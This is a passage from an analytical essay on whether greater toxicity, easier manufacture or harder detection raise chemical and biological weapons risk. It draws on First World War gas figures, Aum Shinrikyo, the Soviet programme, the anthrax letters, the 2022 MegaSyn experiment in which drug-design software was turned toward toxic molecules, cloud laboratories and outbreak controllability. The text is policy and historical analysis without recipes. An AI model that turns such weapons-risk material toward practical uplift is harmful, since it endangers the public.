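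The Foreign Policy Research Institute puts the death rate among men exposed to gas below 5%, which seems to conflict with the 7% for all armies. Most of the gap comes from Russia. Spartacus Educational attributes 56,000 of 91,198 gas deaths to the Russian army, and a widely copied table lists about 420,000 Russian gas casualties. Together these figures give a death rate of 13%, compared with about 4% for the other armies. A higher Russian rate is plausible because Russian troops had worse protection for much of the war. But the Russian figures are close to guesswork, and Ludwig Haber, who wrote a standard history of the subject, suspected that the usual totals were too high.

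For this reason Faith, following Haber, counts only the four countries with reliable records: Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Together they had 496,000 gas casualties. Older tables list about 650,000 for the same four countries, mainly because their figures for France and Germany are much higher.

Meselson and Fitzgerald differ more on gas's share of all casualties, dead and wounded together. Meselson puts it at about 3% of an estimated 15 million on the Western Front, and Fitzgerald at about 30% for the whole war. Fitzgerald's figure cannot be right, because 1.3 million gas casualties would then imply only 4.3 million casualties in total, fewer than half the number of dead he gives. Gas did cause close to 30% of casualties in the American army, which arrived late, when both sides were using gas heavily, so he may have applied an American figure to the whole war.

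Faith also attributes most gas casualties to phosgene, while Fitzgerald attributes most to mustard. The British records support Fitzgerald. Historians usually attribute most of the deaths to phosgene, so Faith may have meant deaths rather than all casualties.

None of these totals is exact. Charles Foulkes, who commanded the British gas troops, admitted that his count left out men who died of gas poisoning after the war. *War Losses* (Prost 2014) argues for a higher estimate of total military deaths than the accepted one. The first correction would raise gas's share of deaths and the second would lower it, and the share probably stays near 1%. Most survivors also recovered fairly quickly. The British army estimated that 70% of its gas casualties were fit for duty again within a few weeks.

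### Why protection mattered more than potency

Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on chemical arms, argued that the value of gas depended mainly on whether the people under attack had protection. Shells filled with mustard or nerve agent could often match or beat the same weight of high explosive against unprotected soldiers, he wrote, but gas was much less effective than explosives against soldiers with masks and protective clothing. A full set of American equipment gave almost complete protection against every known agent, while no comparable equipment existed against blast, fire or shrapnel.

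If this is right, greater toxicity can raise casualties only so far. A mask that keeps out nearly all of a gas also keeps out nearly all of a deadlier one, so casualties are few and doubling the potency adds only a few more.

Meselson's main evidence was the pattern of use. More than 200 wars had taken place since 1918, and he knew of only a few in which anyone had used poison gas, including those in Ethiopia, China and Yemen and the Iran-Iraq war. In each, the victims had little or no protective equipment. He also noted that most modern armies had bought gas masks but only a few had bothered to acquire chemical weapons.

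The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless each kept tens of thousands of tons of chemical weapons. Studies for the US Army in the 1960s had concluded that gas was generally much less effective than conventional weapons at causing casualties among protected troops, so the army instead justified its stockpile by the burden of the protective suits, which slow soldiers down and overheat them. Meselson thought this burden was real but easy to exaggerate. Wearing the full suit over a normal uniform was like fighting in weather 10 degrees Fahrenheit hotter, which mattered in a desert summer but hardly at all in a European spring. A 1975 study for the Defense Department found that its own mathematical model predicted severe effects that no field trial supported.

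Meselson was arguing for a ban on chemical weapons, which negotiators were then close to agreeing on, and he served that cause by arguing that gas was useless to armies. But his claim is easy to check, because a single war in which gas defeated a well-equipped army would refute it, and he found no such war.

The argument applies to civilians only if they are prepared. Britain handed out tens of millions of gas masks early in the Second World War, and both British and German experts concluded that gas would kill fewer people in British cities than explosives. The Kurdish towns and villages that Iraq attacked with gas in 1988 had no such protection, and Scientists for Global Responsibility puts the deaths there at about 5,000. Commuters and concert-goers do not carry masks either, so toxicity could still matter a good deal in a terrorist attack. The experience of armies therefore cannot settle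 whether greater toxicity makes such attacks more dangerous.

### Nerve agents and the Second World War

The largest increase in toxicity came between the world wars, when German chemists looking for insecticides discovered the first nerve agents, tabun in 1936 and sarin soon afterwards. Both were far more toxic than anything used in the First World War. During the Second World War, Germany built up a large stock of tabun. The Allies had nothing like it and did not learn of it until the war was almost over. Germany never used tabun in battle, even when it was losing the war.

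Historians give several explanations, most commonly fear of retaliation. Jonathan Tucker's *War of Nerves* (2006) describes a 1943 meeting at which Otto Ambros, a chemist and industrialist, told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. Ambros was wrong, but the Allies did have plenty of mustard gas, and by 1944 they had the bombers to drop it on German cities.

Frederic Brown's *Chemical Warfare: A Study in Restraints* (1968) put more weight on the armies' lack of readiness to fight with gas, which they had never properly included in their planning. The political scientist Richard Price emphasised a moral taboo. This may have restrained Germany's enemies, but it is hard to believe that it restrained the Nazi government, which was murdering people with poison gas in extermination camps. Some writers also point to Hitler's gassing as a soldier in 1918, but nobody can show that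 it affected his decisions.

Meselson accepted that retaliation may have played a part, but he found documents showing that military staffs doubted gas was worth using. When Churchill asked in 1944 whether gas might help against German missile launches, his planners, who knew only of the older gases, replied that it was unlikely to work better than high explosive. The German evidence is stronger because Hermann Ochsner, who had commanded Germany's chemical troops, presumably knew about tabun. He told British interrogators after the war that the army had not considered gas a useful weapon compared with others.

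These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications. If the staffs were right, even a very large rise in toxicity gave little advantage to an army whose enemy had masks. If Germany held back because it feared retaliation against its cities, nerve agents may have been very useful, and a terrorist group with no cities to lose would not have the same reason for restraint. The German decision is therefore good evidence that a much deadlier weapon need not lead to more deaths, but weak evidence about how much harm the weapon could have done.

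No army used nerve agents in battle until the 1980s, when Iraq used them and mustard gas against Iran. Meselson thought that gas caused only a very small share of Iranian battle casualties, but that both gas and the fear that Iraq would use it on Iranian cities contributed to the collapse in Iranian morale in 1988. Scientists for Global Responsibility gives much higher figures, around 100,000 casualties and 20,000 deaths, but puts a question mark on both. Even if the higher figures are right, gas did not decide the eight-year war, and many of the Iranian units that suffered most were poorly equipped against it.

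### What terrorists have chosen

Most terrorists have not tried to get the most toxic agents, which suggests that high toxicity is not the key to a successful chemical attack. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a review of American strategy, found that people planning chemical attacks have tended to use whatever ordinary industrial chemicals they could get. In the United States, the police and the FBI stopped most of the attacks, which typically involved industrial chemicals rather than agents such as sarin. The best-known exception is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

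This suggests that a lack of toxicity has not been what limits terrorists. However, the review covers only plots that were discovered, and careless plotters are probably easier to catch. Terrorists may also have settled for industrial chemicals because they could not get nerve agents, not because they saw no advantage in them. In that case, more toxic agents would start to matter once they became easier to obtain. The National Academies also worry that rivalry between great powers could let chemical agents or expertise pass from governments to extremist groups.

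### Synthetic opioids: a case where potency did matter

Illicit synthetic opioids are the best evidence that extra potency matters. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, overdoses involving synthetic opioids other than methadone killed about 3,100 Americans in 2013 and about 73,800 in 2022. The 2022 figure is more than four-fifths of the number that gas is thought to have killed in the First World War. Nothing suggests that the number of opioid users grew nearly as much as the number of deaths. Users were mostly taking a far stronger product, often without knowing it.

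Researchers at the RAND Corporation, led by Bryce Pardo, concluded in 2019 that suppliers, not users, had driven the switch from heroin to fentanyl. Because fentanyl was more potent, each dose was cheaper and traffickers had much less to move. Once established in a region, it tended to replace heroin within a few years, as it had in Estonia in the early 2000s. American overdose deaths involving heroin fell from about 15,500 in 2017 to about 4,000 in 2023.

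The switch from heroin to a stronger drug looks like a capability threshold. Few traffickers have a reason to sell the stronger drug while it costs more per dose than heroin, but nearly all of them do once it becomes slightly cheaper. A small change in cost can therefore move a whole market to the stronger drug.

However, the potency was not new, as doctors had used fentanyl, the main drug involved, since the 1960s. An illicit version killed about 1,000 people in and around Chicago, Detroit, Philadelphia and a few other US cities between 2005 and 2007, and the outbreak faded after the Mexican authorities closed a single laboratory. The drug was no stronger ten years later, but by the mid-2010s suppliers could buy it cheaply from many foreign producers, often online. Deaths have since fallen, by more than a third in 2024 alone, and researchers still disagree about why.

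Greater potency probably matters a great deal for weapons, as it did for drugs, when it eases the step that most limits their use. For drug traffickers, that step was producing and moving each dose cheaply. A more potent substance can also go unused for decades until something else changes, so a long quiet period after its discovery does not prove that it is harmless.

The rest of the comparison is weaker. Drug sellers make millions of sales, profit from each one and quickly learn what works, while chemical attacks are rare and earn nothing. Drug users also seek out the product and take it themselves, whereas an attacker has to reach people who would avoid the poison if they could. The sellers did not intend the deaths, which came largely from customers receiving doses they had not expected. The opioid figures show how far potency can raise a death toll when a large market distributes the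 product, and chemical weapons have no such market.

### The 40,000 molecules

The prospect of AI-designed poisons revived the question of toxicity in 2022. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used software called MegaSyn to suggest molecules that might make good drugs. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to explain how such software might be misused. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how Fabio Urbina, a scientist at the company, and Sean Ekins, its chief executive, then set the software to look for toxic molecules, which it normally avoided.

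In under six hours, the software produced about 40,000 candidates. They included the nerve agent VX, although the researchers had not entered its exact structure. They also included other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software predicted to be more toxic than VX. The researchers did not make or test any of the candidates, or check whether anyone could make the new ones. They published a commentary in a scientific journal, withholding some details, and briefed the White House.

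The experiment made headlines around the world, and specialists soon raised objections, one of which was that the predictions were unreliable. Dan Kaszeta, a chemical defence specialist, wrote in European Security & Defence in 2024 that estimating the toxicity of a new compound without test data is little better than guesswork. He added that since almost any compound is poisonous at some dose, software that generates poisons is an "everything generator". Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, compared the new molecules to drug candidates, which often look excellent on a computer and then fail in patients.

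Critics also doubted that anyone needed new poisons. Kaszeta called toxicity "an already solved problem", and von Csefalvay saw no reason to want anything deadlier than VX. He added that existing antidotes would work just as well against a new nerve agent.

The third objection was that designing a molecule had never been the hard part. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has repeatedly proved impossible in practice. She thought it premature to regulate the software before someone had shown that it could readily help produce a weapon. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* points out that AI had not yet produced many miracle drugs, partly because of problems with stability, materials and manufacturing, and that the same problems would slow the development of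 a poison.

Ekins replied to some of this in a blog post, *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* Many people had asked what the work was worth if nobody had made the molecules. He answered that finding VX again was enough validation and a good place to stop. He called the work "incredibly preliminary" and said the aim was to warn other companies, some of which might lack the same ethical checks. A later review of drug design, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, similarly presents the experiment as a demonstration of how easily someone can redirect such software, not of how toxic its new molecules are.

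The reply partly answers the first objection. Software that generates VX without being given its structure can find some real poisons. But only laboratory tests, which the researchers rightly refused to do, could show whether the molecules it ranked above VX are more toxic.

The other two objections would stand even if every prediction were correct. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapon making. That would be true if weapon makers had been short of candidates, but Meselson wrote in 1991 that chemists in several countries had screened hundreds of thousands of substances since 1915 and found no better weapons than the nerve and blister agents already in the stockpiles. The newest American chemical shells, whose production had just ended, released a nerve agent that was almost 50 years old.

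## Whether easier manufacture brings more attackers within reach

Weapon makers have had deadly enough agents for decades, yet very few groups outside governments have managed to make a chemical or biological weapon. If the choice of agent did not hold the other groups back, an easier production method might matter more than a deadlier agent, because it could let people succeed who would otherwise have failed or never tried. How much it would matter depends on what stopped past projects, and those who have studied them most closely mostly blame factors other than a lack of information.

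### What a weapons project needs

A weapons project needs materials, skilled people, an organisation in which they can work together, and usually secrecy. Governments have mostly watched the materials. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who doubted that AI-designed molecules would help weapon makers much, traces this habit to nuclear weapons, where a government that controls enriched uranium and plutonium largely controls access to the bomb. Biological equipment is sold openly because hospitals and drug companies need it. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argued that officials wrongly concluded from this that biological weapons must be easy to make.

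She and a colleague had interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers, and she came to believe that the main barrier is knowledge, much of it tacit. For example, biologists sometimes say that cells look "happy", which they learn to recognize at the bench but can't explain. She once asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said that of course they could. When she asked him to go through the stages one by one, he thought of something else the group would have to know at each stage, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists also changed their minds in this way.

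This is suggestive, but experts asked to list difficulties will usually find some, and the exercise doesn't show how many of them a determined group would overcome.

Organisation and secrecy can be obstacles too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that how a programme divides its work, manages its staff and shares knowledge among them can decide whether it succeeds, and that hiding a programme makes all of this harder. A secret project cannot advertise for specialists or ask outsiders why something went wrong. The National Academies' review of chemical terrorism similarly urged American intelligence agencies to keep their work against chemical weapons from becoming "technologically deterministic", which presumably means they should not expect a weapon to appear just because the technology exists.

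The four requirements affect one another, so they are not quite like the independent steps in the chain model. For example, a technical improvement that saves staff and time also makes a project easier to hide. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 5% chance each year of giving it away. Ten people who need three years then have a 21% chance of staying hidden, while three people who need one year have an 86% chance. The 5% is invented, but any other rate would also favor the smaller, shorter project. A technical improvement could therefore matter even where the main obstacle was secrecy rather than technique.

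Islamic State held the Iraqi city of Mosul, including its university and workshops, from 2014 to 2017, so it did not need to hide. It made and used crude mustard gas, but the gas killed very few people compared with the group's guns and bombs.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Both sides of the argument cite Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo subway attack, more than any other case. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, reports that it had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, along with about two dozen properties and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first said that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections,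 in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

Most of what outsiders know about the weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. His team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Nobody seems to have questioned them in detail about the biological programme before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical one, which had killed people.

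The sect was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and it worked on them, with interruptions, from 1990 to 1995. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The sect released what the programme had made several times in and around Tokyo, but nobody seems to have fallen ill. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

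The chemical programme did produce a weapon. Aum killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, counting one who died years later, and attacked the Tokyo subway the following March. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 deaths for the subway attack, following the US State Department, while *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) quotes a newspaper column that gives 13 deaths and 6,252 injuries. Another victim died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability. The injury figure may include people who were unharmed, because the Council on Foreign Relations describes about 6,000 people who sought medical attention, and many people who go to hospital after a gas attack are frightened but not injured.

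Danzig and colleagues, whose main observations Wittes reprints, attribute much of the trouble to how the sect worked. A small leadership group did most of the important work, which kept it secret but excluded people with useful skills. The hierarchy made it easy to start and fund a weapons programme, but it gave some decisions to people with poor scientific judgement. The sect persuaded, isolated or killed members who objected, which probably discouraged others from reporting bad news.

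The police also disrupted weapons facilities that they did not know existed. In autumn 1990 they arrested three of the sect's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the sect took this as the prelude to a raid and dismantled the facilities. Otherwise the police were remarkably lax. Officers took samples near one of the sect's buildings in 1993 after neighbours complained of a smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

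A modest technical gain would probably not have made the biological programme succeed. Bleek calls its failure overdetermined, meaning that the sect would have overcome one obstacle only to face another. The chemical programme had already got through the hard stages, and Danzig and colleagues judged it more capable than the subway attack alone would suggest. A modest improvement to that programme might well have killed more people, and so might a few more months without police interference.

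Danzig attributed the difference between the two programmes partly to the skills they required. At the study's launch, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow instructions (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, written help would be more useful for making chemical weapons than biological ones. Historians of chemical weapons might think he overestimates how much instructions help, since even large state programmes had great difficulty producing nerve agents.

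The sect's incompetence did not much reassure the people who studied it, because the sect kept trying despite accidents and failures, and many attempts can make up for a low chance of success at each. Faster work would let such a group try more often before somebody stopped it. The columnist David Ignatius, whom CNAS (2011) quoted when it released the study, compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers prove harmless but some are loaded.

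### The Soviet, American and Iraqi programmes

The Soviet bioweapons programme had nearly everything that Aum lacked. Smithson, who visited 16 of its facilities and interviewed more than a hundred of its scientists, estimates in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that it had 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff. Soviet leaders launched the modern programme by secret decree in 1971, a year before the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in 1973, provided cover and about 30,000 of the workers. As late as 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year plan costing a billion dollars.

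Despite these resources, learning was slow. In the 1970s the government founded an institute called Vector and staffed it with excellent virologists, including a famous smallpox expert as director. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced people from another institute to teach them. American scientists, who had started from nothing, told her that it took them about two decades. She also said that experience with one organism helps little with another. Interviews from the 1990s suggest that a civilian physicist likewise needs five to ten years to become a nuclear weapons designer.

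Soviet secrecy added to the difficulty. Smithson describes four levels of access. Newcomers knew only that they were studying microbes, and their managers told them not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories. At the second level they heard that the work was defensive, and they did not learn otherwise until the third. Few people knew everything that went on even in their own institute. The state had earlier set Soviet biology back decades by supporting the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics.

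*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) subtitles its Soviet chapter "failed integration" and its American chapter "scientific progress, operational failure". Smithson is far more impressed by what Soviet scientists achieved, though she relies heavily on defectors and former insiders, who may have reasons to exaggerate. Both could be right, because a programme can do alarming research and still turn little of it into dependable weapons. The Soviet effort was still dangerous. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

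Iraq had less money and fewer specialists. It began a biological weapons program in the 1970s, stopped after a few years with little to show, and started again in the mid-1980s. By the Gulf War of 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, which it never used. United Nations inspectors later forced the government to admit this, despite what Smithson calls "prodigious efforts" to hide it. Iraq is therefore a possible counterexample to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded, and only to a limited extent. Her view holds if success means a weapon that an army could rely on, but not if it means having something to load into a bomb, which might be enough for a terrorist.

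In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a sympathetic review of her book, Adalja (2015) finds ample evidence there that poor management caused trouble even in the most adept programmes. He also notes that she argues only that large-scale production is more likely in some settings than in others, not that it could never happen, and that small attacks are not really her subject.

Kathleen Vogel reached similar conclusions by studying how American intelligence analysts judge biological threats. One case in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) is the American government's false claim, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had mobile factories for biological agents. Vogel argues that analysts concentrate on equipment and new techniques, which are easy to list, and neglect the people and working conditions that make a laboratory productive. This usually leads them to overestimate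 the threat, but they could also miss one if a badly equipped group had the right people.

A modest technical gain would have saved the Soviet and American programmes some years and might have given Iraq better weapons. But none of the three governments used its weapons in a war during these years, mostly for political reasons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and Iraq faced the threat of American and Israeli retaliation. Easier manufacture would have mattered more for governments that never started a programme, but the historical record contains no evidence on this.

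### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland, as the sole culprit. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A committee of the National Academies concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from, and some of his colleagues never accepted that he was guilty.

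If the FBI was right, the attacker was a government scientist with decades of experience, a well-equipped laboratory and a legitimate reason to use it. He did not need manufacture to become easier, because his employer had already supplied everything. The case does not support the idea that novices are close to success. It does count against the view that a weapon always takes a team, since one person apparently made one alone and kept the secret for years.

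The case also shows that having more people with the relevant skills could increase the risk even if weapons stay just as hard to make. Biodefence research grew enormously after 2001, partly because of these letters, and trained many more people to handle dangerous organisms. Nearly all of them will be trustworthy. Screening staff and controlling access to laboratories would have done far more to prevent this attack than restricting technical information.

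### How much a handful of cases can settle

Bleek counts Aum and the anthrax letters as the only two known attempts by anyone not acting for a government to make and spread an airborne biological weapon. Only the letters killed anyone. Averaging the two into a success rate is meaningless, because a sect led by a self-declared prophet has so little in common with an expert inside an army laboratory. Even if they were two random draws from the same pool of attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 99%.

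The known cases are also a biased sample, because successful attacks make headlines while groups that quietly give up may never be discovered. The most important people for this question are those who considered a weapon and decided it was too difficult, since they would be the first to try if the process became easier, but they leave almost no trace. Historians can therefore say with some confidence what hindered the groups that tried, but not how many more would try if those obstacles were smaller.

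*CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of writing on chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism, notes that authors cite Aum both to play down the danger and to stress it. Both have a point, because Aum failed with biological weapons despite money and years of effort, but succeeded with chemical weapons even though it was badly run.

The decades since then are more informative than either reading. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that, after the subway attack, several senior American officials and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. When the review appeared, about 25 years after the attack, nothing on that scale had happened. Laboratory work had become much cheaper in those years, so either its cost was not what held attackers back, or hardly anyone wanted to attack in this way. The long quiet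 period fits both explanations, but only the first concerns how hard the weapons are to make.

### Evidence that skill barriers fall

The need for tacit knowledge can shrink, however, as makers of laboratory equipment sell products that replace skill. Procedures that once took a specialist weeks now come as kits with printed instructions, and machines do much of the repetitive work. Sequencing a human genome cost around $100 million in 2001 and roughly $500 two decades later. iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition for students, had five teams in its first year, 2004, and now attracts several hundred. Since 2006 the scientific journal *JoVE* has published films of experiments, which show readers details that written methods leave out.

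For these reasons, the five years of training at Vector in the 1970s are a poor guide to how long the same learning would take today. Some of what those scientists had to discover is now in textbooks, and a modern student starts with better instruments than they had.

Other evidence suggests that a good deal of tacit knowledge remains. Timothy Errington and colleagues set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers on cancer biology, and reported in 2021 that they had completed 50. They were funded professionals working openly on ordinary biology, but none of the papers described its experiments fully enough for them to plan a repeat without asking the original scientists for more information. However, repeating someone's exact result is harder than getting a procedure to work at all, and the original scientists could have written down many of the missing details.

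Companies also develop standard products where there is a market for them. Thousands of laboratories need to copy DNA, so they can buy kits for it. Nobody can legally sell a product that replaces weapons experience, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mainly argues that civilian work does not teach it. The barriers have therefore probably fallen faster in the parts of a project that resemble ordinary research than in the rest. In the chain model, many steps have become easier, but the binding step much less so. That would explain why cheaper laboratory work has not brought more attacks. It would also mean that making the binding step easier would have a larger effect now than in 1990.

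### Planning software and remote laboratories

Software that plans how to make a molecule, and laboratories that carry out experiments with little human handling, might simplify the steps that kits have not. A working group of scientific advisers to the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty body, assessed both in *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026).

The group agrees with the historians that making highly toxic chemicals illicitly has required a lot of tacit knowledge, as well as ingredients, specialised equipment and suppliers. It finds that software can now do some of the planning. Such programs learn from large databases of reactions and suggest a series of steps to a desired molecule, which saves time and lowers the technical barrier to making a plan. The other obstacles remain, because a plan does not supply ingredients or equipment.

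A cloud laboratory is a facility full of robots that customers direct over the internet, while the operator's staff and machines handle all the materials. The OPCW group cites a RAND Corporation count of 15 organisations that run one. These laboratories mainly widen access to experiments. A self-driving laboratory also chooses each new experiment based on the last result, so its users need to understand less about the work. The group concludes that the two together could reduce reliance on tacit expertise and weaken some of the traditional signs by which inspectors recognise a weapons programme.

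The group reports that automated laboratories remain "most widely deployed in advanced research environments", though commercial services and modular equipment are spreading and the field is "rapidly professionalising". According to one review the group cites, their long-term course is difficult to predict because cost, intellectual property and security all affect it. The group's evidence on automation comes largely from reviews of legitimate research. An automated laboratory that works well for experts in materials science may be of little use to someone who cannot tell whether the result is right.

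Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, reached a less alarming conclusion after a year of surveys, interviews and a workshop with specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Over the next five to ten years, they expected incremental gains for chemical weapons and "new efficiencies, old hurdles" for biological ones, because AI can act directly only on work that has been digitized or automated, and much of a weapons project is neither. They add that greater capability does not by itself make anyone want to use it. These conclusions are informed opinion rather than measurement, as they more or less acknowledge when they call much of the literature speculative. Their reasoning also implies that AI could contribute more where automated laboratories do the physical work.

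### Where the binding step is moving

The explanation that best fits this history is that the binding step, the one that most limits a project, shifts from case to case. Skill and organisation limited Aum's biological work, time and police pressure limited its chemical work, and the only barrier left for the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters was his own willingness. A simple steep curve fits poorly, because large gains in ordinary laboratory work should then have produced a visible rise in attempts or successes, and they did not. Nothing in this history looks like a tipping point either, since no quantity in weapon making corresponds to a reproduction number of 1, above which projects would start to succeed by themselves.

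A single group can cross a capability threshold when it gets past the step that holds it back. But different steps hold different groups back, so a gradual improvement would let them through at different times, and the total risk would rise fairly smoothly. The risk could rise sharply if an improvement removed the same obstacle for everybody at once. Software or an online service could do this because it can reach a very large number of people in a week, whereas apprenticeship trains only a few at a time.

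The operator of a service can also check who the customers are, keep records and refuse jobs. The OPCW group therefore recommends that the organisation monitor these laboratories, and it expects controls on access and job submission to become more important as remote work spreads. If machines take over the skilled work, getting an account may become the main obstacle for many would-be attackers.

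## Whether weapons that are harder to detect cross a threshold

A remote laboratory might detect a weapons project when it checks a customer, inspectors might find the programme, or doctors might recognise the first victims. People who call a weapon "hard to detect" don't always say which kind of detection they mean, although each affects a different part of the risk formula. A supplier who refuses an order makes a project less likely to succeed. Inspection lets other governments discover a programme and put pressure on it, so fewer attacks take place. Early warning gives victims and doctors time, which reduces the harm from an attack.

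### Time to respond

When the warning of a poison attack comes late, fewer people put on masks or leave in time, and treatment starts later. If the weapon is a contagious disease, a late warning also gives people who don't know they are infected more time to infect others.

SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) and COVID-19, which are caused by related coronaviruses, show how much this matters. SARS broke out in China in late 2002 and spread abroad. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* lists 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. On 5 July 2003, WHO announced in *Disease Outbreak News* that all known chains of transmission had been broken. COVID-19 still circulates. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* lists 7.0 million reported deaths from it in 2020 to 2023, and estimates 22.1 million deaths above the normal number, some due to disrupted health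 care.

Deadliness cannot explain the difference, since SARS killed nearly 10% of its known patients, a far larger share than COVID-19 did. Health authorities used broadly similar methods against both diseases, looking for people with symptoms, testing them and isolating those who were infected. A 2021 review, *Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infection*, points out that the two viruses survive about equally well in the air and on surfaces. It suggests that the crucial difference could be silent spread, in which people without symptoms infect others.

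*Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) shows why spread without symptoms matters. Suppose each infected person would infect R others, and a share θ of those infections happen while the person has no symptoms. If everyone isolates perfectly as soon as symptoms appear, only that share remains, so each case infects R × θ others. The outbreak shrinks if R × θ is below 1, or equivalently if θ is below 1/R.

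SARS was well below this line. Virus levels in patients peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, so hospitals could isolate them before they became most infectious. Fraser and colleagues estimated that R was between 2 and 4 in Hong Kong and that θ was under 11%, so with perfect isolation each case would have infected fewer than 0.5 others on average. For pandemic influenza, they estimated that θ was between 30 and 50% and predicted that it would be difficult to control through isolation and contact tracing.

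In *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021) estimated that 59% of infections came from people without symptoms, with about 35% from people who had not yet fallen ill and 24% from people who never would. If each case infected three others on average, perfectly isolating people once they had symptoms would have reduced that number only to about 1.8.

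The 59% comes from a simple model and, according to the paper, lacks precision. Under the most cautious assumptions, the share was only a little over 25%, which at an R of 3 would put COVID-19 below the threshold too. But most of the combinations of assumptions tested gave at least 50%, and no country isolates every patient on the first day of symptoms.

By the earlier test of comparing the effects of equal increases, θ has a real threshold. With R = 3, perfect isolation of people with symptoms, and one infected traveller in a city of a million, raising θ from 20 to 30% increases the average outbreak from 2.5 cases to 10. A rise from 30 to 40% increases it to about 98,000, and a rise from 40 to 50% increases it to about 340,000. The jump occurs between 30 and 40% because the number of people each case infects passes 1 in that range.

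However, the threshold's position depends on what defenders do. Under Fraser and colleagues' formula for imperfect isolation, SARS with an R of 3 and a θ of 11% would have been almost exactly at the tipping point if isolation had been only 75% effective. Delay in isolating patients has the same effect as a higher θ, and patients in Hong Kong were still taking two days or more to reach hospital during the outbreak.

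In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) call R and θ a useful rule of thumb but list many other factors that affect control. Contact tracers have less time when people infect others soon after being infected. Outbreaks tend to spread faster in cities, though patients there may also be diagnosed sooner. Mass testing can find infected people who have no symptoms, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Whether an outbreak counts as controllable also depends on the goal, which might be to eliminate the disease, stop cases from rising or just keep hospitals from being overwhelmed.

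*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, a 2013 modelling paper, also shows the value of early detection. With R below 1.5 and a strong response, the chance of an epidemic was under 10%, and most of that risk came from unnoticed outbreaks. When the authorities learned of the escape in time, they contained it in nearly every simulation, typically after three infections. The assumed response was drastic, though, and included closing 90% of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks.

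### Inspection and the edge of a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors three lists of chemicals to look for, called schedules. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, while the other two cover chemicals that also have peaceful uses. Governments must declare certain activities with listed chemicals and accept inspections.

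A chemical is either on such a list or not, so two equally dangerous chemicals can be subject to very different duties. Like a speed limit, the list sets a fixed line because officials need a yes-or-no answer when they decide whether to demand a declaration.

The convention's general ban on chemicals meant as weapons, known as the general-purpose criterion, also covers chemicals missing from its lists, such as chlorine. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes that chlorine is unlisted and very widely used in industry, but that attackers have also used it as a weapon in recent years. The general ban outlaws its use as a weapon without the burden that listing it for strict control would place on thousands of ordinary businesses.

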